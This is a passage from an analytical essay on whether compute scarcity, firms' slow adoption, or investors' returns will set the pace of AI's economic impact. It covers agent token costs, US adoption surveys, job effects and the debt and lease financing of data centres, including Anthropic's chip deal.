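In this example, scarce compute limits automation but doesn't stop it. With 30 million chip-hours, firms still automate tasks that used to account for $240 million of the economy's $560 million monthly wage bill, and nobody is paid to answer emails any more. This is consistent with Flight's prediction, since he expected labour to stay cheaper only for certain tasks. In a further note in June, Citadel Securities described prices as rationing scarce compute toward its most valuable uses. It expected a narrower group of rich and capable firms to use the most demanding AI, while the rest of the economy used simpler models.

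Wages can change too. If displaced workers accept lower pay, *w* falls and firms stop automating sooner. More people keep their jobs but earn less, so the fall in spending that CitriniResearch describes could still happen in a milder form.

The constraint also eases as builders add capacity. In the scenario, the hyperscalers spend $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres, or $600–800 billion a year. Four companies' combined plans for 2026 already fall in that range, and Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2028 is more than twice as high. Higher component prices account for part of the difference, but the actual build-out is probably still larger than the scenario's.

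### Testing the quadratic claim

Flight's claim is correct for attention, the part of a model's calculation that relates each token to all the tokens before it. Doubling the text quadruples that work. The rest of the calculation takes the same amount of work for every token, so it grows only in proportion to the text. Epoch AI calculated that Kimi K2.6's output drops fortyfold when the input is 16 times longer, which reflects both parts. That drop is much closer to the factor of 16 that proportional growth would give than to the factor of 256 from quadratic growth.

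Agents add to this because they resend their whole history to the model at every turn, so the total number of tokens processed grows nearly with the square of the number of turns. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 55,000 tokens in total over 10 turns and 5.05 million over 100 turns, or 92 times as many.

Caching removes most of the expense, because a server can store the results of its calculations on the earlier text and process only what is new. Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, recalculated the cost of 600 published runs by coding agents and found that 98.6% of the input tokens could come from a cache, typically at a tenth of the normal price. Ignoring the discount overstated the cost of the runs about sevenfold. The cost still grew faster than the number of turns, because the user pays for a token again at every later turn, though at the lower price. *Context Has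 a Price* (2026) makes the same point.

Real working sessions appear to be even closer to proportional growth. In the agent records behind *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), the cached text an agent read per turn grew only 1.4-fold during a task. Agents inherited most of their context from earlier work in the same session, so it was already long when the task began. Companies can also cap the context. Uber's systems automatically condense an agent's history when it reaches 400,000 tokens, which limits the cost of each further turn.

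Caching helps less with memory than with arithmetic. The chips still have to hold the stored history and read it for every new token, so a shortage of high-bandwidth memory could make long tasks more expensive than one would expect from the cache discount.

Flight's argument would have a gap even if it accounted perfectly for context length, because a complex task is not necessarily a long one for a model. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 software problems for which experts had estimated how long a professional would need. The problems that experts thought harder tended to use more tokens, but the rank correlation was only 0.32 (1 would be perfect agreement). About 11% of the problems rated at more than an hour used fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes.

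But the same experiment supports Flight's broader point. Coding agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as a multi-turn conversation about code. If firms move from asking chatbots for advice to giving agents whole tasks, they will need far more compute, even if their needs don't grow quadratically after that.

### Less compute per task

Uber is also a good example of how users respond to high bills. Medisetty (2026), in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, reports that the company's weekly agent requests grew 9.4-fold between February and August 2026, while its total AI spending was roughly stable from April. With the model held constant, the cost per session fell 52% from its June peak. Some of the savings came from keeping useless text out of the context. In one test, an agent used 1.4 million tokens when it fetched 50 rows of a wide table through a standard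 tool, but 900 tokens when it ran the same query from a script.

These are one company's figures for its own work. Uber also moved some tasks to cheaper models, so stable spending doesn't prove that its use of computing was stable, and Rogelberg noted that Neppalli Naga did not say whether the company was using more or less than before. Still, four months after Flight cited Uber as a sign that cost would hold AI back, Uber's engineers were using far more AI without a matching rise in the bill.

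Savings of this kind lead firms to automate more work, but they do not necessarily end the shortage. A brief by the consultancy Bain, which Rogelberg cites, found that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%, so total spending must have risen to about 2.75 times its earlier level. In *Elastic Expectations*, Flight (2026) acknowledged in August that token prices had fallen 40% since the end of June while chip rents held firm, and argued that the price that matters is the cost of a useful unit of work. Falling token prices alongside firm chip rents are what one would expect from the last row of the invented example, where tasks get cheaper, firms automate more of them and the chips stay fully used.

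### When dearer AI costs more jobs

The two halves of Flight's argument are in tension. He expects expensive compute to protect workers from replacement, but he also expects AI to raise hiring by lowering firms' costs and letting them sell more. If compute is expensive, costs fall less and firms have less reason to expand.

Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market in which this second effect dominates. It has 300 people and 25 firms, each firm starts with eight positions, and AI systems apply for the jobs alongside people. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant, dismiss a person when the wage savings over 12 periods exceed the cost of firing, and open new positions when they expect the extra sales to pay for them. Wages never change. Fofanah varied the cost of an AI worker and ran each version 30 times with AI and 30 times without.

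| AI cost as share of human wage | Rise in unemployment | Fewer people in work | Dismissals per run | Positions with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.1 points | 12.2 | 22 | 312 |
| 80% | 7.0 points | 20.9 | 22 | 297 |
| 90% | 7.5 points | 22.4 | 0 | 290 |
| 100% | 9.2 points | 27.7 | 0 | 277 |

When AI cost 70% of the wage, expansion became profitable and firms went from 250 positions to 312. People got some of the new jobs, which offset much of the replacement. When AI cost the full wage, firms dismissed nobody, but they grew less and AI still filled many of the openings. AI systems applied to five firms per period, while a person typically found one opening. Limiting AI to one application per period lowered the rise in unemployment only from 9.2 to 8.5 points, because AI applicants had other advantages, such as never holding out for better pay.

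The result depends on how much more firms can sell when they cut prices. In the main version, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%. When Fofanah raised that response to 4%, with AI costing 70% of the wage, the increase in unemployment shrank from 4.1 percentage points to 0.7.

Fofanah presents the numbers as an illustration of a mechanism, not as estimates for a real economy. A more serious limit for the capacity argument is that the simulated supply of AI workers never runs out. Firms pay more for AI but can still hire as much of it as they like, whereas in Flight's argument the price is high because there isn't enough. The tests also stop where AI costs as much as a person, short of Flight's boundary. If the number of AI workers were fixed, people would fill the openings that AI could not, and expensive compute might well save jobs after all. Still, the simulation gives reason to doubt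 that one job would be saved for every task that remains too expensive to automate.

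## The view that firms' adoption will set the pace

People who expect adoption to set the pace think new data centres will change little until managers have reorganised the work. Suppose an insurance company could buy as much AI as it wanted at a low price. Its staff would write letters and summaries faster. But before AI could settle claims, the company would have to connect it to the policy records, decide which cases still need a person, work out who is liable when the system wrongly refuses a claim, and train staff to handle the exceptions. More chips would do little to speed this up. Proponents of this view think most companies are in the same position.

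### From a working model to changed work

The best-known case for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between invention, innovation, which turns an invention into useful products, and diffusion, which is the widespread adoption of those products. In an example from a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens only when many law firms adopt the tool.

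In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, when people change what they do because the tool exists. He also stresses the gap between models and products, since a good test score doesn't show whether a product is useful. The later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. It applies this even to a hypothetical AI that improves itself. That is the most disputable part of the case, because a sufficiently capable AI could do some of the adapting. Coding agents can already write the software that connects a model to a company's records.

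Proponents of this view mainly compare AI adoption to the electrification of factories. Owners who only swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt factories with a motor on each machine and arranged the machines in the order of the work. Offices can use AI over the internet on computers they already own, so the delay of several decades is a poor forecast for AI. But the insurer's questions about records, staff and liability remain.

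### Why reorganisation takes years

Firms that adopt a major new technology spend heavily on new processes and training before they see a return. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes how this affects productivity statistics. National accounts treat most of this spending as a running cost, not an investment, so measured productivity dips at first and rises steeply later.

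Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing to redesign the work around AI, so output falls to 90. In the third year all 100 are back and make 115 units. Productivity appears to fall by 10% and then jump by 28% (115 ÷ 90), although the lasting improvement is 15%. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that counting this kind of hidden investment related to computer hardware and software would raise US productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official level. They inferred the size of the investment from companies' stock-market values, so the estimate depends on investors having valued those companies accurately.

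The J-curve also makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret, because they could mean either that firms are still reorganising or that AI isn't much use to them. Direct evidence on how firms use AI is more helpful. The Census Bureau's *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that, between November 2025 and January 2026, 57% of firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66% used it only to help people with their tasks. Firms that built AI into more functions and invested more in it were more likely to report job cuts. Use by individual workers had no significant link to job cuts once the analysis allowed for those two factors. This is only a correlation, but it fits the view that AI changes employment where firms reorganise around it, which few had done.

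Access to data can also hold firms back, because some of the data AI needs exists only inside companies, such as call transcripts or a law firm's old cases. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data about a task comes from doing that task or similar ones. Automation can start fast, but with a fixed stock of capital, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power law. In the simplest version, the share halves between years 1 and 2, again by year 4 and again by year 8, so each halving takes twice as long as the last. The model is stylised, and these years aren't forecasts. In the model, people keep the remaining tasks partly because compute is too expensive to use on them, so a lack of data and a lack of chips compound each other.

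Citadel Securities added liability and trust to the list in its February reply to CitriniResearch. Trust takes time to build, for statistical as well as psychological reasons. The insurer has to check about 30,000 claims and find no serious errors to be 95% confident that its system makes them in fewer than one claim in 10,000. It may have to repeat the check if it changes the model.

Because some firms get through all this sooner than others, adoption usually follows an S-curve. It starts slowly, speeds up as costs fall and firms copy one another, and levels off when the firms that are left have little to gain. The usual formula is

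*share of firms using AI = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))*

where *K* is the ceiling, *r* the speed and *m* the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling.

### How many firms and workers use AI

Published adoption rates range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) attributes the gaps between three of them, from the Census Bureau, the payments company Ramp and the consultancy McKinsey, to differences in who was counted and what counted as use. Two surveys of workers give rates in between. FRED publishes results from one, the online Real-Time Population Survey, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, and Kemp describes the other, by Gallup, in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*.

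| Source | Who it covers | What counts as use | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses with employees | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 24.6%, early October 2026 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | US workers aged 18–64 | yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | 45.2%, second quarter of 2026 |
| Gallup | US employees | any use of AI in their role | 52%, second quarter of 2026 |
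| Ramp | US businesses in its payment data | paying for an AI product that month | 55.9%, September 2026 |
| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | nearly nine in ten, May–June 2026 |

Firm size explains much of the difference between the Census figure and the workers' figures. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, reports that 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more account for over half of all workers. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, reports that large firms also use AI more, with 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees using it by October 2026, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four.

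The Census survey is the best guide to how widely US firms use AI, but its wording has changed twice. The bureau contacts 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and around 20,000 answered each round in late 2025. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", and the share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10%. The bureau then asked about use "in any of its business functions", and the share rose to 17.3%.

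Since October 2026, following an executive order, the question has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the first two results under the new wording were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the change has not visibly moved the total. International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of businesses now answer that they do not know, up from 10–11% in late 2025, but nobody has established that the new name is the cause.

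The period between the two changes gives a usable trend, with the share of US firms using AI rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. An S-curve through those two points, with a ceiling of 100%, reaches about 50% at the end of 2028, and a straight line reaches 43%. Two points can't determine the shape of a curve, but on either path about half of US firms or more would still not be using AI by then.

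A working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reported by TechInformed, compared firms' plans to use AI with their later use. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Firms had been too optimistic in 2023, when they expected the number of users to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%.

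### Users and intensity

A firm counts as an AI user whether one person there asks a chatbot for a slogan or it runs agents all night. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that Ramp's index also leaves out how much AI each business uses.

The Real-Time Population Survey also measures hours, though from workers' own estimates. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. The share of all working hours assisted by AI rose from about 4.1% to 6.3% over the same period. If users work average hours, AI assisted about 16% of the typical weekly user's working hours, up from about 15%. Most of the growth therefore came from more people using AI rather than from each user using it more.

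Workers in the survey put the time saved at 2.2% of all working hours, which would be a little over two hours for each weekly user in a 40-hour week. A separate household survey found savings in a similar range. Of workers who had used AI in the past week, a quarter said it saved them less than an hour and 31% said one to two hours, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026).

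Frequent use is growing. Allen's figures show daily use for work rising from about 9% to 12% of workers in the year to November 2025, roughly as fast as overall use, although Citadel Securities described daily use in the same survey as "unexpectedly stable" in February. The share of US adults using AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, as Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*. This increase is much steeper, but it includes private use and people without jobs. Later polls will not be directly comparable, because Epoch AI changed the top answer to "5 or more days" in October, according to its *Polling on AI usage* (2026).

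The best evidence that AI is taking over work, rather than just helping with it, comes from Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). In July 2026, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed US adults, recruited by random address sampling, about ten common office tasks. It asked whether AI now handled all or nearly all of any task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. One in five said yes for at least one task, most often data analysis (7.1%).

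For most tasks, though, AI did only part of the work. Among people who design software, 57% used AI for it and 10% left all or nearly all of the work to AI. For every other task, less than 7% left that much to AI. Roughly one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before.

The same pattern appears across occupations. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that at least a fifth of workers use generative AI in 80% of occupations and for 40% of job tasks. But the share of tasks for which at least half of workers use it is below 3%, according to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the paper. People who do similar work differ widely in how much they use AI. Measures of what AI could do explain only about half of the variation between workers, so light use isn't simply a result of AI being unable to help with someone's job.

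### Effects on jobs so far

Few firms report any change in employment because of AI. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the round from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The answers two years earlier were almost the same.

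Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% on average, whereas employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Even the executives' forecast is small compared with CitriniResearch's scenario. They may also have little basis for it, since they used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

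Job advertisements don't show a collapse either. Postings for software engineers, one of the occupations most exposed to AI, were up 11% on the year in February 2026, according to Citadel Securities. But postings can recover without beginners getting the jobs, and the most worrying studies concern young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22–25 in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13% relative to less exposed work after generative AI spread. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

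Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, found a similar fall in junior employment at firms that had advertised for people to integrate AI into their work. The fall came mostly from hiring fewer juniors, not from dismissing more. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology could account for some of both results. If AI is the main cause, though, layoff counts miss much of its effect, because they leave out people who were never hired.

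Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people employers typically lay off or discharge each month. The bank believes AI is hurting employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of technology. Companies' explanations may overstate AI's role, because it is a more flattering reason for layoffs than weak sales, or understate it, because some managers would rather not mention AI.

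The bank also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Subtracting the layoffs from this figure would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because the layoffs are a total over three and a half years, and many of those people have since found other work, while the construction figure is the number of extra jobs at one time. A laid-off graphic designer also can't easily take a construction job. Still, building data centres has probably had a more visible effect on US employment so far than the AI running in them.

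### Heavy users can exhaust the chips

Chips can be scarce even if the average firm adopts AI slowly, because agents use far more tokens than chatbots. At the ratio from Bai and colleagues' experiment, an agent's task uses 1,200 times as many tokens as a chatbot conversation. If a group of 1,000 office workers included 400 who each had one chatbot conversation a day and ten developers who each gave an agent one task a day, the developers would use 30 times as many tokens as the chatbot users.

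| Change | Total units a day | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12,400 | – |
| Another 400 people start using the chatbot | 12,800 | 3% |
| The ten developers each run a second agent | 24,400 | 97% |

The ten developers make up 1% of the staff and use 97% of the tokens. Caching lowers their share of the compute, but they would still account for three-quarters of it even if an agent's task needed only 120 times as much compute as a conversation.

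Allen raises the same possibility, that token use in a few areas such as software engineering could be enough to justify the investment in AI. Different firms can face different limits at the same time. A software company may want more compute than it can get at a good price, while an insurer is still arguing about who may see its policy records. Surveys that count firms weight the two equally, but data-centre operators mainly notice the software company's demand. New capacity would then raise output first in software and much more slowly in the rest of the economy.

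This also makes the figures on working hours less useful for estimating demand for chips. A developer who supervises five agents for an hour reports one assisted hour, the same as a colleague who spends an hour rewording emails with a chatbot.

### What ample access would reveal

If a shortage of compute is holding firms back, those that suddenly get plenty of cheap AI should use much more of it within weeks. If the need to reorganise is holding them back, their use should rise a little and then stall until managers change how the work is done.

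An experiment by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, comes close to this test. It covered 7,137 office workers at 66 firms and gave a random selection of them an AI tool inside their email, meeting and writing software. About 80% of those with access used it, and in the second half of the six-month trial the users spent two fewer hours a week on email. The researchers detected no other change in how much work people did or in the mix of their tasks. This is close to what the adoption view predicts, since most workers with access used the tool but their work was reorganised little. But the tool was an early assistant, much less capable than the agents of 2026, and six months is a short time to redesign a job.

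Gallup's evidence also suggests that access to AI is only a start. In the second quarter of 2026, 45% of workers who used AI for one or two purposes said it had made them more productive, compared with 90% of those who used it for seven or more, though Kemp warns that people who find AI valuable may look for more ways to use it. *AI at Work, Quantified* summarises an earlier Gallup poll in which employees with strongly supportive managers were more likely to use AI, and many light users and non-users said they wanted to keep working as they do now.

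A better test would randomly assign firms to receive a year of nearly unlimited AI agents, paid help with redesigning their work, or both. It would have to measure finished work rather than tokens, since people will waste some free tokens. A company can also raise token use just by rewarding it, as with Uber's leaderboards for AI use.

Falling prices already provide a rough version of the first part. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past three years, according to Epoch AI research that Stewart (2026) summarises in *The Epoch Brief*. At that rate, the cost would have fallen more than ninefold between November 2025 and October 2026, while the share of US firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. Some firms may be waiting for better models, not cheaper ones, but price is unlikely to be what keeps most of the other three-quarters from using AI.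 This conclusion does not extend to firms that already use agents, as the rapid growth in Uber's agent requests showed.

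## The view that investors' returns will set the pace

If firms take years to find uses for AI, the companies building data centres may run out of money before they run out of sites or chips. Builders spend money up to two years before they can bill customers, and the chips wear out or become outdated within about six years. People who hold this view accept that investors will fund some years of losses, but doubt that they will keep doing so while spending grows much faster than the cash coming in.

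*AI Capex Arms Race*, a blog post using figures up to February 2026, compares the build-out to a leveraged buyout, in which investors borrow heavily to buy a company and repay the loan from its earnings. The deal works if the company earns more than the borrowed money costs. It can fail if earnings disappoint, interest rates rise, or good earnings arrive too late. A data centre could therefore bankrupt its first owner even if it was worth building.

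### What one gigawatt has to earn

A rough calculation shows how much revenue a new site needs. Take 1 GW of IT power at Epoch AI's typical cost, $30 billion for chips and other hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Assume that the hardware lasts five years, the building lasts 20, and all the money costs 8% a year, whether it comes from lenders or shareholders. The level yearly payment that recovers a purchase price with interest is

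*payment = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))*

where *r* is the interest rate and *n* the life in years.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other hardware | $30bn over 5 years | $7.5bn |
| Building and power equipment | $14bn over 20 years | $1.4bn |
| Electricity | 1.3 GW at 70% load, $75 per megawatt-hour | $0.6bn |
| Staff, repairs, insurance, property tax | 2% of the purchase price | $0.9bn |
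| Total | | $10.4bn |

The company that sells the AI also has costs that grow with sales, such as customer support and commissions. If these take 30% of revenue, 70% is left to pay for the site, and

*revenue needed = 10.4 ÷ 0.7 ≈ $14.9 billion a year*

The 70% is close to the margin Patkar and colleagues expected on AI revenue in 2028. Their figure may already account for electricity, in which case the example counts it twice, but electricity is too small a cost to change the result much.

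Some of the other assumptions matter a great deal.

| Change to the example | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|
| None | $14.9bn |
| Chips last 7 years | $12.4bn |
| Chips last 3 years | $20.8bn |
| Money costs 12% | $16.7bn |
| Margin is 50% | $20.8bn |
| Revenue starts a year late | $15.9bn |
| Chips earn 20% less each year | $19.6bn in year 1, $10.5bn in year 5 |

Raising the cost of capital by half adds 12% to the revenue needed, while cutting the chips' life from five years to three adds 40%. Lenders therefore have more reason to worry about how long chips stay useful than about interest rates rising by a few percentage points. Rents for older chips have been rising, which supports assuming a longer life.

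The last row bears on a question raised in *AI Capex Arms Race*: what happens if the cost of inference falls a hundredfold before the equipment has paid for itself? Cheaper tokens don't reduce what a chip earns if it produces enough extra tokens to offset the lower price and customers buy them all. The chip earns less when token prices fall faster than output per chip rises, or when newer chips undercut it. Its owner then has to recover most of the cost in the first two or three years.

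The example also assumes that every chip serves paying customers. If a developer keeps a third of them for research, it must earn the whole $14.9 billion from the other two-thirds.

Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by 12) passed $47 billion in May 2026, which would pay for about 3 GW of data-centre capacity. The 90 GW that Morgan Stanley expects builders to add between 2025 and 2028 would need about $1.3 trillion a year in revenue. Patkar and colleagues thought in 2025 that generative AI could bring in more than $1 trillion in 2028, up from $45 billion in 2024. Even that forecast, which assumed more than twentyfold growth in four years, falls somewhat short. The comparison is imperfect, because some of the capacity will do ordinary cloud work or improve the owners' advertising, and neither counts as AI sales. But it shows why investors care so much about whether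 AI revenue keeps multiplying.

### Where the money comes from

Revenue on that scale is still years away, so data-centre construction needs other funding in the meantime. In their 2025 forecast, Patkar and colleagues divided the $1.5 trillion financing gap among several kinds of outside investor.

| Source of money, 2025–2028 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' cash flow | $1,400bn |
| Private credit | $800bn |
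| Private equity, venture capital and governments | $350bn |
| Corporate bonds | $200bn |
| Securitised debt | $150bn |

Private credit means loans that investment funds and insurers negotiate directly with the borrower. These loans suit data centres because each site is large and different from the others, and the lender can take the site as security. Securitised debt usually comes later. A developer builds with a construction loan, waits until a tenant is paying rent, then repays the loan by selling bonds backed by the rent or the property.

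Morgan Stanley's analysts expected the hyperscalers to generate almost $3 trillion from operations over the four years and to spend about $1.6 trillion on capex. They still forecast a financing gap because other companies would do much of the building and the hyperscalers would want to pay shareholders and keep a reserve. Patkar and colleagues thought the hyperscalers' willingness to borrow would be a tighter limit than their ability to do so.

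Four of the hyperscalers planned to spend at least $735 billion in 2026 alone, almost half of what the bank had expected the group to spend over four years. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. It found that capex was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow (the cash a business generates before investment) by about 23%. If those trends continued, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, though starting the cash-flow trend at a different date moved that point by about a quarter either way.

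It happened a little sooner, as the five companies' combined capex was already above their operating cash flow in the second quarter (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Amazon alone had come close even earlier. Its free cash flow (what remains after capex) fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, even though its operating cash flow rose 30% (The Next Web, 2026).

The five hyperscalers were still very profitable. Buying a server uses its full price in cash at once but reduces profit gradually over the server's life, so a fast-growing builder can report record profits and have no cash left over. But if the two growth rates continued for another year after the crossing, capex would be 38% higher than cash flow (1.70 ÷ 1.23), and the companies would need outside money for more than a quarter of their spending.

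The companies also differ widely. On Epoch AI's trends, Oracle had already crossed by early 2026, while Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta later that year and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. A shortage of outside money in 2027 would hurt Oracle long before Microsoft.

The companies have already raised large sums. Alphabet sold $85 billion of shares, and Amazon and Nvidia issued bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Patkar and colleagues had assumed $200 billion of extra bonds from large technology companies in total through 2028.

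The Federal Reserve's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* gives a broader count, as described in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such debt made up about 31% of new investment-grade bonds from nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6%. The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' share of investment-grade issuance at only 8%, but that share excludes chipmakers and data-centre operators, and the total appears to include bonds from banks.

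### Leases and guarantees

The Fed found that, besides their borrowing, Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle had more than $3 trillion of obligations that don't appear on their balance sheets as debt. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, recalculated the figure from the companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion.

| Type of obligation, mid-2026 | Amount | Share |
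|---|---|---|
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1,930bn | 61% |
| Leases that have not started | $1,140bn | 36% |
| Guarantees for other companies | $115bn | 4% |

Cape Fear Advisors is a small newsletter, and its lease figure appears somewhat higher than the one in the Fed's chart, but the proportions are probably about right. Nearly all of the $3 trillion is for things the companies intend to use themselves. The total also counts payments due over many years at face value, so comparing it directly with debt overstates its size.

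Leasing usually costs more than borrowing. In 2025 Patkar and colleagues put the yield on large technology companies' bonds at around 5% and the yield on leasing a data centre from a developer in the high single digits or above. Hyperscalers still sign leases because the developer provides a site with power and permits, and because a lease adds little to their reported debt when they sign it. The developer then uses the lease to get a construction loan. The lender is in effect relying on both the hyperscaler's promise to pay rent and a developer that may be much weaker financially.

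Guarantees are smaller but matter more to whether money will run out, since companies pay on them only when something has gone wrong. By mid-2026 Alphabet had given $51 billion in guarantees, Broadcom $29 billion and Meta $28 billion. In August Nvidia added one of up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio that the developer SB Energy is building for OpenAI. Nvidia pays if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to make up a missed payment, and the maximum declines over 20 years. This contract nearly doubled total guarantees, to $220 billion.

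Meta's guarantee for its Louisiana campus is a residual value guarantee, a promise that the buildings will be worth at least a certain amount when the lease ends. Meta has recorded no liability for it because it considers a payment improbable. Makers of AI chips often give a similar guarantee on the resale value of chips that a customer has pledged to its lenders, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's report. The lender then doesn't have to estimate what a four-year-old chip will sell for, because the chipmaker has taken on that risk.

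### How lenders paid for Anthropic's chips

In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors committed to the project, most of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

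The larger part pays for chips. AI XPV Platform, a company set up for the purpose, is borrowing $34.5 billion from investors led by funds run by the asset manager Apollo. It uses the money to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems, which it leases to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the debt. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the amount they have lent is never much more than the value of the equipment securing it.

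The debt comes in three tranches, which are groups of lenders with different claims on the same payments.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6bn | 1 point above Treasury yields | yes |
| A2 | $24bn | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | no |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits from sales of TPU systems, can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom covers any remaining shortfall on their debt, up to a reported $29 billion. The B lenders get whatever is left of the proceeds after the A1 and A2 lenders have been repaid in full. Suppose the default came when the whole $34.5 billion was outstanding, and leave out fees and unpaid interest.

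| Racks sell for | A1 and A2 receive | of which Broadcom pays | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33bn | $30bn | nothing | $3bn |
| $20bn | $30bn | $10bn | nothing |
| $0.5bn | $29.5bn | $29bn | nothing |

The senior lenders lose money only if the racks are almost worthless or Broadcom can't pay, so they are lending to Broadcom more than to Anthropic. The B lenders are betting on Anthropic, and they charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. As Epoch AI points out, part of this premium is for being repaid last, so Broadcom's support is worth at most 2.75 points to an A2 lender.

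The premium also roughly indicates how risky the B lenders thought Anthropic was. If they expected to lose half their money in a default, and wanted only to match A2's return on average, 2.75 points would compensate for a default probability of about 5% a year. Lenders normally want a higher average return for bearing risk, so their actual estimate was probably lower. They saw a real risk of default but were still willing to lend.

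Anthropic's position also improved quickly. Repaying $34.5 billion evenly over five years at about 6% interest would cost about $8.2 billion a year. That was nearly all of the company's annualised revenue when it announced the project, but about 17% of its annualised revenue in May 2026.

The rest of the debt, $15.2 billion, pays for five sites with 1.43 GW of IT power. At each site, a project company borrows the money, builds the data centre and leases it to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google protects the lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At Lake Mariner, the site whose terms Epoch AI describes most fully, Google received in return rights to acquire shares in the developer, TeraWulf.

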